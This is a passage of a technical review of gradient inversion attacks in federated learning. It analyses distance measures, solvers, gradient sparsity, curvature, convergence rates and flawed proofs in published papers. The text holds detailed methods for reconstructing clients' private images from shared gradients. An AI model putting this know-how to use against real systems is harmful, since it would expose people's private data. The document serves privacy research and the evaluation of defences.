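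Differences in gradient length can mislead a search that uses the Euclidean distance. Suppose the target gradient has length 0.05, and the attacker starts from a random dummy image that the network misclassifies, whose gradient has length 5 and is at right angles to the target. The squared distance is 25.0025, and nearly all of it comes from the length of the dummy gradient. The attacker can reduce it by making the network confident about the dummy image. A dummy image with a zero gradient would have a squared distance of 0.0025, 10,000 times smaller, even if it looked nothing like the client's image. Shortening the dummy gradient alone would not reduce the cosine distance.

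Shorter gradients also reduce the Euclidean distance relative to the penalty from an image prior. If both gradients become 100 times shorter, their squared distance becomes 10,000 times smaller, while the penalty stays the same. With a prior weight that worked early in training, the penalty can then dominate the gradient term.

A small Euclidean distance does not prove a good match either. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FedLeak attack, examined this using iDLG, a version of DLG that works out the label before searching for the image. On a ReLU network with three hidden layers, the unsquared distance settled at 0.15 to 0.2, with individual entries differing by only about 0.0001. In a network with four million weights, differences of that size add up to a distance of 0.2. The reconstructions scored only 10 to 11 dB.

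For comparison, Fan and colleagues added noise to the true images and measured how far the gradients moved. Even when they shifted every pixel up or down by 16 levels out of 255, the average distance stayed below 0.1. The reconstructed images therefore matched the target gradient less closely than the noisy copies did, so the searches had not converged.

### Separating the distance from the solver

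The comparison that made the cosine distance popular used 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks. Geiping and colleagues reported these mean PSNRs, in decibels:

| Network | Weights | Euclidean distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small sigmoid network | trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet20-4 | untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
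| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

On the small network, training reduced the Euclidean attack's score by 33 dB and left the cosine attack's score unchanged. This fits the explanation that shorter gradients weaken only the Euclidean attack, but on the ResNet both scores fell.

On the small untrained network, the cosine attack reached only 18 dB, while the Euclidean attack averaged 46 dB on the same images. Missing information does not explain the gap, because the Euclidean result shows that the gradients contain enough for a better reconstruction, and the cosine distance discards only a gradient's length, which is a single number. The cosine attack also used a different solver and, on this network, total variation, so the table does not show which change lowered the accuracy.

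Geiping and colleagues also changed these components one at a time, on a trained ResNet-18 and ten CIFAR-10 images. The full attack scored 20.1 dB. Replacing the cosine distance with the Euclidean distance lowered this to 15.1 dB, and replacing Adam with L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1 dB. Removing total variation made almost no difference. The solver therefore had a larger effect than the distance on this network, so much of the Euclidean attack's poor performance on ResNets probably came from L-BFGS.

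Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, compared the distances more evenly. They used Adam and total variation throughout and tried 480 combinations of settings for each distance. The clients added noise to their gradients, or set a random half of the entries to zero and then added noise. These are the mean PSNRs, in decibels, for 100 CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional ReLU network:

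| Change to the gradient | Training steps | Euclidean | Absolute differences | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 500 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Laplacian noise | 0 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Laplacian noise | 500 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| Half the entries zeroed, then Gaussian noise | 0 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| Half the entries zeroed, then Gaussian noise | 500 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |

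With noise alone, the choice of distance changed reconstruction quality by about 1 dB at most. Balunović and colleagues explain these differences by treating each distance as an assumption about how the received gradient differs from the exact one. Minimising the squared Euclidean distance suits Gaussian errors, while minimising the sum of absolute differences suits Laplacian errors, which are more often large. The cosine distance had a clearer advantage when clients also set some gradient entries to zero.

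The cosine distance could still have a larger advantage on exact gradients than these results show, since noise limits the quality of any reconstruction. A network after 500 steps is also less confident than a fully trained one.

### Weight initialisation and gradient sparsity

An untrained network's gradient depends on the distribution of its random starting weights. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *SAPAG*, found that weights drawn from a normal distribution give a gradient with most entries close to zero and a few large ones. The Euclidean distance squares each mismatch, so a mismatch ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. They argue that the search therefore begins by fitting a few entries and neglects the rest.

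One alternative distance is $Q\,(1 - e^{-\lVert g - g^* \rVert^2/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target gradient's entries and $Q$ gives earlier layers more weight. Beyond a certain size, a larger mismatch has less influence on the search. On a sigmoid LeNet, DLG recovered CIFAR-100 images at 43.9 dB with uniformly distributed weights, but at only 3.8 dB with normally distributed weights. With the new distance and the same solver, the attack reached 32.4 dB on the normally initialised network, so the gradient contained enough information for a good reconstruction that DLG had failed to find.

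Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, link the effect of initialisation to gradient sparsity, the share of entries that are zero. In a ReLU network, a channel that is inactive across the whole picture produces such zeros. They ran Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack on a ResNet-18, using 20 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from the face dataset CelebA-HQ, and varied the starting weights:

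| Starting weights | CIFAR-10 sparsity | CIFAR-10 PSNR | CelebA-HQ sparsity | CelebA-HQ PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.241 | 37.9 dB | 0.203 | 18.9 dB |
| Orthogonal | 0.266 | 28.2 dB | 0.213 | 17.0 dB |
| Normal | 0.284 | 22.7 dB | 0.240 | 13.3 dB |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | not reported | not reported | 0.344 | 11.2 dB |

Sparser gradients went with worse reconstructions. The correlation between sparsity and PSNR was −0.677 on CelebA-HQ and −0.478 on CIFAR-10. This does not show that sparsity causes the worse reconstructions, because the starting weights also affect the size of the gradient's entries and the curvature of the objective. The pattern does not hold for every image. One face scored 19.0 dB with a sparsity of 0.21 under orthogonal weights, but 16.5 dB with a slightly lower sparsity of 0.20 under normal weights.

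Zhu, Yang and colleagues also infer that matching directions is more robust to sparsity than matching magnitudes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.555 for iDLG, which uses the Euclidean distance, and −0.478 for the cosine attack, but with so few images this difference is weak evidence. In their main experiment, on normally initialised networks, iDLG scored higher than the cosine attack on CIFAR-10 (25.5 dB against 22.7 dB).

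### The coarse-to-fine attack

Zhu, Yang and colleagues built a two-stage attack on these observations. In the coarse stage, the attacker minimises

$$d_1 = 1 - \cos(g, g^*) + \lambda_1\bigl(1 - \cos(g_S, g^*_S)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of positions at which the target gradient is not zero. The added term compares directions at those positions only. If the target is (3, 4, 0) and the dummy gradient is (3, 4, 5), the ordinary cosine distance is 0.29, but the distance over $S$ is zero. More generally,

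$$\cos(g, g^*) = \cos(g_S, g^*_S)\,\frac{\lVert g_S \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

so the two terms differ only in whether they penalise dummy entries where the target has zeros. The added term is a small adjustment, since $\lambda_1$ is 0.05 and the attack switches it on only after 18,000 of the stage's 30,000 iterations.

*Learning to Invert* (2022) had already compared only the non-zero entries, for clients that delete part of the gradient before sending it. The attacker should ignore the zeros left by deletion because they are false values, whereas the zeros in an unaltered sparse gradient are genuine.

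The fine stage starts from the best coarse image and brings the magnitudes back in:

$$d_2 = 1 - \cos(g, g^*) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \frac{|g_j - g^*_j|}{1 + |g^*_j|}.$$

The attack sets $\lambda_2$ to one over the number of entries, which turns the sum into an average. For target entries much larger than 1, the fraction is close to the relative error, so a few large entries cannot dominate the average. For small entries, it is close to the absolute difference. Most entries are probably small in practice. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a gradient of length 5 would have a typical entry of around 0.0015, and the fraction would nearly equal the absolute difference.

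#### Results on single images

The main comparison used a normally initialised ResNet-18, one image per gradient and 20 trials per dataset. These are the mean PSNRs of the new attack and of the best of the six older ones, in decibels:

| Images | Coarse-to-fine | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 25.5 (iDLG) |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.7 | 25.9 (iDLG) |
| ImageNet | 20.5 | 15.6 (HFGradInv) |
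| CelebA-HQ | 20.6 | 14.8 (HFGradInv) |
| Lung and colon tissue | 21.2 | 14.2 (Geiping and colleagues) |

HFGradInv is a cosine attack that gives different layers different weights. The paper's abstract reports a "200% PSNR gain" on CIFAR-10, from 25.4 to 47.7 dB. The number of decibels rises by 88%, not 200%, though percentages mean little on a logarithmic scale. The 22.3 dB gain corresponds to about 170 times less squared error, and the typical pixel error falls from about 5% of the brightness range to 0.4%.

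The 47.7 dB average also probably combines some images recovered almost exactly with others that came out much worse. An image recovered at 47.7 dB would normally have an SSIM very close to 1, but the mean SSIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.894. AGIC, another cosine attack that reweights layers, averaged only 22.6 dB but had a slightly better LPIPS (0.022 against 0.026).

The gains were smaller when Zhu, Yang and colleagues averaged over different kinds of starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the new attack scored 41.4 dB, against 32.9 dB for Geiping and colleagues' attack. On CelebA-HQ, it scored 19.5 dB, against 18.0 dB for HFGradInv. Averaged over five stages of training on CIFAR-10, it beat the best older attack by less than 5 dB.

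#### Where the improvement comes from

Zhu, Yang and colleagues added the components one by one to Geiping and colleagues' attack and measured the effect on CelebA-HQ:

| Version of the attack | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 13.3 dB | 0.902 |
| with a rescaled total variation weight | 14.8 dB | 0.664 |
| with the coarse-stage objective as well | 14.7 dB | 0.654 |
| with the fine stage as well | 20.6 dB | 0.445 |

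The term for non-zero entries, the part of the attack that deals most directly with sparsity, made almost no difference. The fine stage added 5.9 dB, but it combined the magnitude term with another 30,000 iterations and a step size ten times smaller. The ablation does not isolate the effect of the magnitude term, because it has no run that continues the coarse stage with the same extra iterations and smaller steps.

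The paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. It reports 12.6 dB for Geiping and colleagues' attack on CelebA-HQ in the main comparison, but 13.3 dB elsewhere. The complete new attack has an SSIM of 0.549 in the main comparison and 0.455 in the ablation, although its PSNR and LPIPS are identical in both.

#### Batches and computing costs

With up to eight images per gradient, the coarse-to-fine attack still outperformed the older ones, but at 16 or more its advantage in PSNR disappeared. The next table averages over four kinds of starting weights, with the PSNR for batches of 16 before the slash and for batches of 32 after it. In the paper, the batch-32 averages of the coarse-to-fine attack and HFGradInv are swapped between tissue and faces. The individual results give these values, in decibels:

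| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Lung and colon tissue | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine | 10.9 / 10.4 | 10.3 / 10.6 | 13.2 / 12.1 |
| HFGradInv | 11.8 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 13.4 / 12.3 |
| FedLeak | 12.4 / 12.2 | 11.2 / 11.5 | 11.1 / 11.1 |

The coarse-to-fine attack never had the highest PSNR, though it often did better on LPIPS and SSIM. All of these scores are too poor for the reconstructions to contain fine detail.

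Each run of the new attack takes 60,000 iterations, compared with at most 30,000 for the older attacks. Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran every attack five times per trial and kept the best result, so the new attack could use 300,000 iterations for one reconstruction. The paper gives no running times and does not test the older attacks at 60,000 iterations per run, so the comparison shows what the new attack can achieve but not whether it converges faster.

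The ranking also depends on the network. FedLeak already combined the cosine distance with absolute differences, but in one fixed sum rather than in stages. It scored only 14.0 dB on single CIFAR-10 images in the main comparison, but when Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran its released code in its original setup, with batches of 16 images, FedLeak outperformed their own attack. That setup replaces ReLU with sigmoid units and computes gradients in training mode, whereas the main comparison uses inference mode.

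## Curvature and the rate of convergence

A search can become very slow near the true image even when the client sends an exact gradient and the attacker has picked a suitable solver and distance. Its speed there depends on the curvature of the objective, which comes from the Jacobian $J$ that relates changes in the pixels to changes in the gradient.

### The curvature at the true image

Suppose the dummy image differs from the true image $x^*$ by a small error $d$. To first order, its gradient then differs from the target gradient by $Jd$, so the squared Euclidean distance is

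$$D_E \approx \lVert Jd \rVert^2 = d^\top J^\top J\, d.$$

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction, is therefore $2J^\top J$. *Foreseeing Reconstruction Quality of Gradient Inversion* derives the same matrix without the factor of 2, which affects step sizes but not comparisons between images.

Farther from the true image, the Hessian has a second part:

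$$\nabla^2 D_E = 2J^\top J + 2\sum_k r_k \nabla^2 g_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the mismatch in the $k$-th entry of the gradient. At the true image every mismatch is zero and the sum vanishes. Elsewhere the sum can make the curvature negative, which allows the objective to have several minima. The matrix $J^\top J$ therefore describes the end of a successful run much better than its beginning.

Since the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between the rescaled gradients, its curvature depends on how the rescaled gradient changes with the pixels. Lengthening a gradient does not turn it, so only the part of $Jd$ at right angles to the target gradient counts, and the rescaling divides that part by the target's length. The Hessian is

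$$H_C = \frac{1}{\lVert g^* \rVert^2}\, J^\top P J, \qquad P = I - \frac{g^* g^{*\top}}{\lVert g^* \rVert^2},$$

where $P$ removes whatever lies along the target gradient.

Smaller gradients do not necessarily flatten the cosine objective, because it divides by the gradients' norms. If training makes both the gradient and the Jacobian 100 times smaller, the Euclidean curvature falls by a factor of 10,000 but the cosine curvature stays the same.

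The projection removes only one direction in the space of gradients, but that can be enough to lose a feature of the image. In Zhu and Blaschko's bias-free ReLU network, for example, the cosine distance loses the brightness because $Jx^*$ is parallel to $g^*$, so $PJx^* = 0$. Apart from the rescaling, each eigenvalue of $J^\top P J$ lies between the corresponding eigenvalue of $J^\top J$ and the next smaller one.

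### Fast and slow directions

A singular value decomposition of $J$ splits any image error into perpendicular patterns, each with its own singular value $s_i$. Adding one unit of pattern $i$ to the image changes the gradient by $s_i$. If $a_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in the current error, then

$$D_E \approx \sum_i s_i^2 a_i^2,$$

and one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies each $a_i$ by $1 - 2\eta s_i^2$.

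The same $\eta$ applies to every pattern. If it exceeds $1/s_{\max}^2$, the error in the steepest pattern grows with each step. An $\eta$ small enough to avoid this may barely reduce the error in the flattest pattern at each step.

Take an image with just two patterns, whose singular values are 10 and 1. The curvatures are 200 and 2, so the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100. The best fixed step size is $1/(10^2 + 1^2) = 1/101$. It multiplies the first error by −99/101 and the second by 99/101, so both shrink by about 2% per step. Reducing them a hundredfold takes

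$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln(101/99)} \approx 230 \text{ steps}.$$

With singular values of 100 and 1, the condition number is 10,000 and the factor becomes 9,999/10,001, so the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps. For large condition numbers, the number of steps is roughly 2.3 times the condition number.

During such a run, the attack can appear to have converged before it has. Suppose the singular values are again 10 and 1, the error in each pattern starts at 1, and the step size is slightly different, at 1/200. The first step removes the fast error and reduces the objective from 101 to 0.98, a fall of 99%. But the slow error only falls from 1 to 0.99, so about half of the squared image error remains. After that, the objective falls by 2% per step. An attacker who stopped once the objective had dropped by 99% would keep almost all of the slow pattern's error, even though this gradient determines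 both patterns exactly.

If the slow singular value were 0.001 instead of 1, the hundredfold reduction would take about 230 million steps. If it were zero, the pattern would have no first-order effect on the gradient, and the linearised search would never correct it. Watching the objective over any practical number of steps would not distinguish these two cases. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* also separates slow convergence from missing information, and argues that most earlier work assumed the latter caused failures. It proves that the gradient alone is enough to recover training samples if the network is moderately wide.

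*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) contains an example of slow convergence from outside privacy research. The task is to find the kinks of a piecewise linear curve from its $n$ values. A fixed, invertible matrix maps the kinks to the values, so the values determine the kinks completely. But the matrix's condition number grows at least in proportion to $n^{3.5}$. At that rate, doubling $n$ multiplies the condition number by about 11, and the number of gradient descent steps needed grows with it.

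These step counts apply to plain gradient descent, but attackers mostly use other solvers. Well-tuned momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the number of steps grow with the square root of the condition number, which would reduce the 23,000 steps to a few hundred. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from step to step, and with exact line searches it would solve the two-pattern example in two steps. This helps explain its success on small smooth networks. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each pixel, which helps when the loss is steeper for some pixels than for others. However, a slow pattern is usually spread over many pixels, and no set of per-pixel step sizes can target that pattern alone.

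### Measurements of the spectrum

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, computed the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ for LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On both datasets, a few eigenvalues were around 0.01 and the largest was at least 1. The condition number is therefore roughly 100 or more, and plain gradient descent would need at least about 230 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. If the condition number is close to 100, slow patterns are not a major obstacle on this small network.

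For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues report that $J^\top J$ is often singular in practice, with many eigenvalues far below the largest. They added a small constant to the matrix before inverting it and tuned the constant so that their predictions fitted the measured errors. This keeps the calculation stable, but it doesn't show whether the smallest eigenvalues are tiny or exactly zero. Tiny eigenvalues make the search slow, whereas zero eigenvalues mean the gradient lacks information needed for the reconstruction.

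In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning ViT-Small, a vision transformer. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains only small low-rank matrices added to the network. The server receives about 21 million gradient entries from full fine-tuning and about 3.5 million from the LoRA version they tested. Even the smaller number is more than a thousand times the 3,072 pixel values of a 32 × 32 colour image, so by a simple count there are more equations than unknowns in both cases.

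They therefore measured how many directions the gradient effectively responds to. With $q_i = s_i^2 / \sum_j s_j^2$, the share of the total squared singular values that belongs to pattern $i$, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Bigr).$$

They also counted how many patterns make up 90, 95 and 99% of the total. They found a lower dimension under LoRA than under full fine-tuning and link this to ambiguity, where several images produce nearly the same gradient.

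However, a low effective rank does not establish that. In the example with singular values of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.06 and a single pattern makes up 99% of the total, yet the gradient determines both patterns. These measures depend almost entirely on the fast patterns, so a fall in effective rank can mean either lost information or only a larger spread between singular values. Badiya and colleagues recognise the second possibility when they describe the map from image to gradient as often ill-conditioned, even when the gradient has more entries than the image has pixels.

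### Curvature as a predictor of failure

Hong and colleagues used the curvature to predict which images an attack will recover badly. Two theorems about a single step of gradient descent on the squared Euclidean distance provide the motivation. Let $L_g$ and $M_g$ be bounds on how much the gradient changes with the image:

$$M_g \lVert x - y \rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert \;\le\; L_g \lVert x - y \rVert .$$

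The first theorem gives a lower bound of $\lVert \nabla D_E \rVert^2 / (4L_g^2)$ on how much a step of size $1/(2L_g^2)$ reduces the objective. The second gives an upper bound of $\lVert \nabla D_E \rVert^2 / (4M_g^2)$ on the reduction from any sufficiently small step. Both theorems rely on a first-order approximation of $g$.

Since $L_g$ and $M_g$ are in the denominators, Hong and colleagues hypothesise that smaller values allow sharper drops and so make an image easier to recover. Near the true image, they replace the two constants with the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian and use these as predictors. Strictly, the eigenvalues correspond to the squares of $L_g$ and $M_g$, but squaring does not change a ranking.

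The theorems hold up, but the hypothesis does not follow from them, because the comparison treats $\nabla D_E$ as fixed while the curvature varies. Near the true image $\nabla D_E = 2J^\top J d$, which grows with the curvature. For a single pattern with singular value $s$ and error $a$, the objective is $s^2a^2$ and its derivative is $2s^2a$. The guaranteed drop is

$$\frac{(2s^2a)^2}{4s^2} = s^2a^2,$$

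which is the whole objective. One step finishes the job whether the pattern is steep or shallow.

With two patterns, the rate of convergence depends on the ratio of their singular values. If these are again 10 and 1, with an error of 1 in the slow pattern only, the objective is 1, the squared length of its derivative is 4, and the guaranteed drop is 4/400, or 1% of the objective. Multiplying the whole Jacobian by ten raises the objective to 100 and the guaranteed drop to 1, which is still 1%. The hypothesis is even wrong about the direction of the smallest eigenvalue's effect. Lowering that eigenvalue while the largest stays fixed raises the upper bound in the second theorem, but it also worsens the condition number, which slows the search.

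The absolute level of the curvature can matter for other reasons. An attacker who used one fixed step size for every image would overshoot on images with high curvature. Hong and colleagues used Adam, whose steps hardly change when the objective is multiplied by a constant. But they also added a total variation penalty, and the balance between that penalty and the gradient term depends on the level of the curvature.

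#### The rank correlations

Hong and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 validation images from each of five datasets: the two CIFAR datasets, ImageNet, and ImageNet's ten-class subsets ImageNette and ImageWoof. They attacked trained versions of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG9 and ResNet8 on the four smaller datasets, and they attacked ResNet18 and ShuffleNet on full ImageNet. They ran each attack from three seeds and kept the best result.

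They then ranked the images by mean squared error and by each predictor, computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings within each network, and averaged the correlations over networks. A correlation of 1 means the predictor puts the images in the right order, with the worst reconstruction at the highest predictor value. They compared the eigenvalues with the length of the target gradient, which is commonly used as a rule of thumb, with shorter gradients considered safer.

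| Attack and images | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Euclidean, CIFAR-100 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Euclidean, ImageNette | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Euclidean, ImageWoof | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Euclidean, ImageNet | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Cosine, CIFAR-10 | −0.28 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Cosine, CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
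| Cosine, ImageNette | −0.13 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cosine, ImageWoof | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Cosine, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The eigenvalues in each row are for the distance that the attack used. For cosine attacks on the smaller datasets, the smallest eigenvalue is a good predictor and gradient length is close to useless (on CIFAR-10, the correlations are 0.64 and −0.28). For Euclidean attacks, the eigenvalue's advantage is modest except on ImageNette and ImageWoof. Where the correlation for gradient length is positive, longer gradients went with worse reconstructions, which contradicts the rule of thumb. Hong and colleagues suspect that the overall scale of the gradient drives both its length and the Jacobian.

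The largest eigenvalue is no better a predictor than gradient length for cosine attacks on CIFAR-10, and both eigenvalues predict little for cosine attacks on ImageNet. When squared error is replaced with LPIPS, a neural-network measure of image similarity, the correlations for Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 are −0.15 and −0.20, so high curvature went with slightly better images by that measure.

Most of the table supports the finding that, within a given network, images with high curvature are harder to recover. The table does not support the explanation in terms of convergence speed, because that would require the ratio of the two eigenvalues. Hong and colleagues report correlations only for each eigenvalue separately and for the geometric mean of the largest Euclidean eigenvalue and the smallest cosine one, which is intended for clients who don't know which distance the attacker will use.

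In this data both eigenvalues rise with the error. If the whole Jacobian were scaled up for some images, both eigenvalues would rise together and their ratio would stay the same. Some property of the image may cause both the larger eigenvalues and the larger error. For example, a finely textured picture might change the gradient strongly and also be reconstructed less accurately under a penalty that smooths it, but the experiment does not test this.

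The smallest eigenvalue is also difficult to compute. Hong and colleagues find the largest one, $\lambda_{\max}$, by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian $H$ until the steepest pattern dominates. They then do the same with $\lambda_{\max} I - H$, whose largest eigenvalue corresponds to the smallest one of $H$. This avoids storing the Hessian, but if many eigenvalues are clustered near zero, the second round converges slowly and may return a blend of them. The column for the smallest eigenvalue may therefore describe the flat patterns in general rather than the flattest one.

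### High sensitivity as a sign of leakage

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, interpret the same matrix in the opposite way, treating a large Jacobian as a sign of more leakage. If the gradient hardly changes when the image changes, the objective has a flat minimum, so many different images match the gradient about equally well and the attacker cannot tell which is right. Mo and colleagues use the Jacobian to compare the layers of a network, whereas Hong and colleagues use it to compare images.

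Mo and colleagues' main measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. Like the largest eigenvalue, it mostly reflects the fast patterns. Singular values of 10 and 1 give a norm of 10.05, and values of 10 and 0 give 10, although the gradient determines both patterns in the first case and only one in the second. Mo and colleagues also note that a layer can have a larger norm simply because it has more weights.

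Some evidence for their reading comes from a comparison of whole networks. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, estimated the size of the Jacobian for six networks by projecting the gradient onto 1,000 random directions. They then attacked each network with 256 × 256 images, using a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. These are the results with unperturbed gradients, where MLP stands for a network made only of fully connected layers:

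| Network | Jacobian size | PSNR on CelebA faces | PSNR on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.17 | 10.8 dB | 10.0 dB |
| MLP, 5 layers | 8.71 | 45.1 dB | 26.4 dB |
| VGGNet16 | 10.74 | 40.8 dB | 22.8 dB |
| Small convolutional network | 18.51 | 41.1 dB | 26.0 dB |
| MLP, 4 layers | 20.85 | 45.1 dB | 34.4 dB |
| MLP, 3 layers | 52.73 | 43.4 dB | 38.3 dB |

Meng and colleagues conclude that networks with a larger Jacobian are consistently more vulnerable. On CelebA, though, the pattern depends almost entirely on ResNet18, and the other five networks are in no particular order. Three of the six networks begin with a fully connected layer, from which an attacker can usually calculate the input by division, so curvature isn't needed to explain their high scores. The other three, all convolutional, are in the predicted order on both datasets, but they also differ in depth and design, which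 could explain the order instead.

These results are consistent with the correlations of Hong and colleagues, because a network with a larger Jacobian can leak more on average while the steepest images within that network are the hardest to recover. The two groups also study different causes of failure. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes explicitly by assuming a perfect attacker who always finds the minimum. Under that assumption, only the information in the gradient matters, and small singular values protect the client because noise in the gradient first hides the patterns that correspond to them. For a real attacker with an exact gradient, the spread of the singular values determines how long the search takes. Multiplying all the singular values by ten would make the image ten times less sensitive to a given error in the gradient but would not change the condition number.

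### A bound on the final error

Guo and colleagues go beyond single steps and bound the error at the end of a run. Their theorem covers gradient descent on an objective $f$, made up of the gradient distance and possibly an image prior. It assumes that the curvature of $f$ lies between $\mu > 0$ and $L$ everywhere, a property known as strong convexity and smoothness. After $I$ iterations on a batch of $B$ images with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$,

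$$\lVert \hat{x} - x^* \rVert \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu+L}\right)^{I} \lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert + \frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu+L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa .$$

The first term is the part of the starting error that the search has not yet removed. With a condition number of 100, each step multiplies it by 100/101, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 steps, twice as many as with the best fixed step size. The second term is error that further steps do not reduce. It grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, and Guo and colleagues present this as a theoretical reason why attacks get worse as either increases. The proof has several problems that undermine this conclusion.

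#### The step size

The theorem allows any step size up to $\sqrt{2/(\mu+L)}$. This includes zero, at which the image never changes, yet the first term of the bound still shrinks. The two-pattern example has curvatures of 2 and 200, so the theorem allows step sizes up to about 0.0995. Gradient descent on this example diverges above 0.01, and at 0.0995 the error in the fast pattern grows almost 19-fold with each step.

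The mistake is a missing factor $\eta$ in one term of the expansion of the squared error after a step. With the factor restored, the lemma that Guo and colleagues use requires a step size of at most $2/(\mu+L)$. The stated rate then holds for a step size of $1/L$, so this part of the theorem is easy to repair.

#### The number of pixels

The factor $\sqrt{BCHW}$ comes from a line that mistakenly writes the length of a vector as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, rather than the square root of the sum of their squares. Since $\kappa$ already bounds the length, the factor is unnecessary. With the error corrected and a step size of $1/L$, the floor is $\kappa(\mu+L)/(\mu L)$, which does not depend explicitly on the number of pixels or images. These numbers could still affect the floor through $\kappa$, $\mu$ or $L$, but the theorem does not specify how.

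Even as stated, the bound does not predict a lower PSNR for larger batches or images. Its left-hand side is the length of the whole error, whose square is $BCHW$ times the mean squared error. If $\kappa$, $\mu$ and $L$ stay fixed, a floor proportional to $\sqrt{BCHW}$ therefore corresponds to the same mean squared error for any batch size and resolution. Guo and colleagues' experiments do show worse reconstructions for larger batches and images, but this theorem does not explain that result.

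#### The constant κ

In this bound, $\kappa$ measures the difference between the derivative of the objective in one training round and the average of such derivatives over $T$ rounds. It is not a condition number. The client is assumed to have sent gradients of the same private batch in these rounds, under different weights. The algorithm in the theorem uses a single round's gradient and never computes the average.

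With an exact gradient and no image prior, the true image already minimises the single-round objective. Under the theorem's assumptions, the standard argument therefore applies to that objective directly, without averaging, and the error shrinks to zero. If the attacker adds a prior, some error remains because the prior moves the minimum away from the true image. For a prior $\lambda\omega(x)$, strong convexity limits this shift to $\lambda\lVert\nabla\omega(x^*)\rVert/\mu$. A small $\mu$ permits a large shift, so even a weak prior can strongly influence the patterns that converge slowly.

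#### The convexity assumption

The result is also only an upper bound, so the attack may still succeed when the right-hand side is large. A small value guarantees success only if the objective is strongly convex.

This assumption fails for batches. Suppose a batch contains two different images, A and B, with the same label. The client averages their gradients, so swapping the images leaves the target gradient unchanged, and the attacker's objective, the gradient distance, is zero for both orders. If it were strongly convex, it would have to be negative halfway between them, where both slots hold the same blend of A and B, but a distance cannot be negative. Dark twins rule out strong convexity for single images in the same way. The assumption can hold in a small neighbourhood of the true image if all singular values of $J$ are above zero, and the repaired bound then describes the final stage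 of a search, after it has reached that neighbourhood.

#### A later convergence proof

At each denoising step, the diffusion attack of Meng and colleagues moves the image a fixed distance, set by the noise schedule, in the direction that most reduces the gradient distance. They prove that the gradient distance falls at every step if it is smooth and strongly convex in the image. They also prove an upper bound on how much it can fall in one step, and this bound increases with the largest singular value of the Jacobian.

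The first theorem lacks a condition that ties the length of a step to the remaining error. With the objective $x^2$ and a current error of 0.1, a step of length 1 in the right direction ends at −0.9 and raises the objective from 0.01 to 0.81. The assumptions also don't fit the attack's objective. Meng and colleagues use the unsquared Euclidean distance. Close to the true image, this distance grows in proportion to the error along any straight line. It is therefore not smooth at the minimum, where it has a sharp point, and not strongly convex, because it has no curvature along the line.

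The theorem on the size of each decrease also assumes that the Jacobian has full rank. Zhang and colleagues found that this assumption often fails in deep networks, at least to within numerical precision.

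## Batches of several images and their labels

A client usually computes its gradient on a batch of images. For $N$ images it sends the average

$$g^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$. The attacker now has $N$ times as many pixels to find, but the gradient has no more entries than before. Eight CIFAR-10 images have 24,576 pixel values, and 48 ImageNet images at 224 × 224 have about 7.2 million. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so even then the gradient has more entries than there are unknowns, although such a count does not prove that it determines the images.

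### How averaging affects the search

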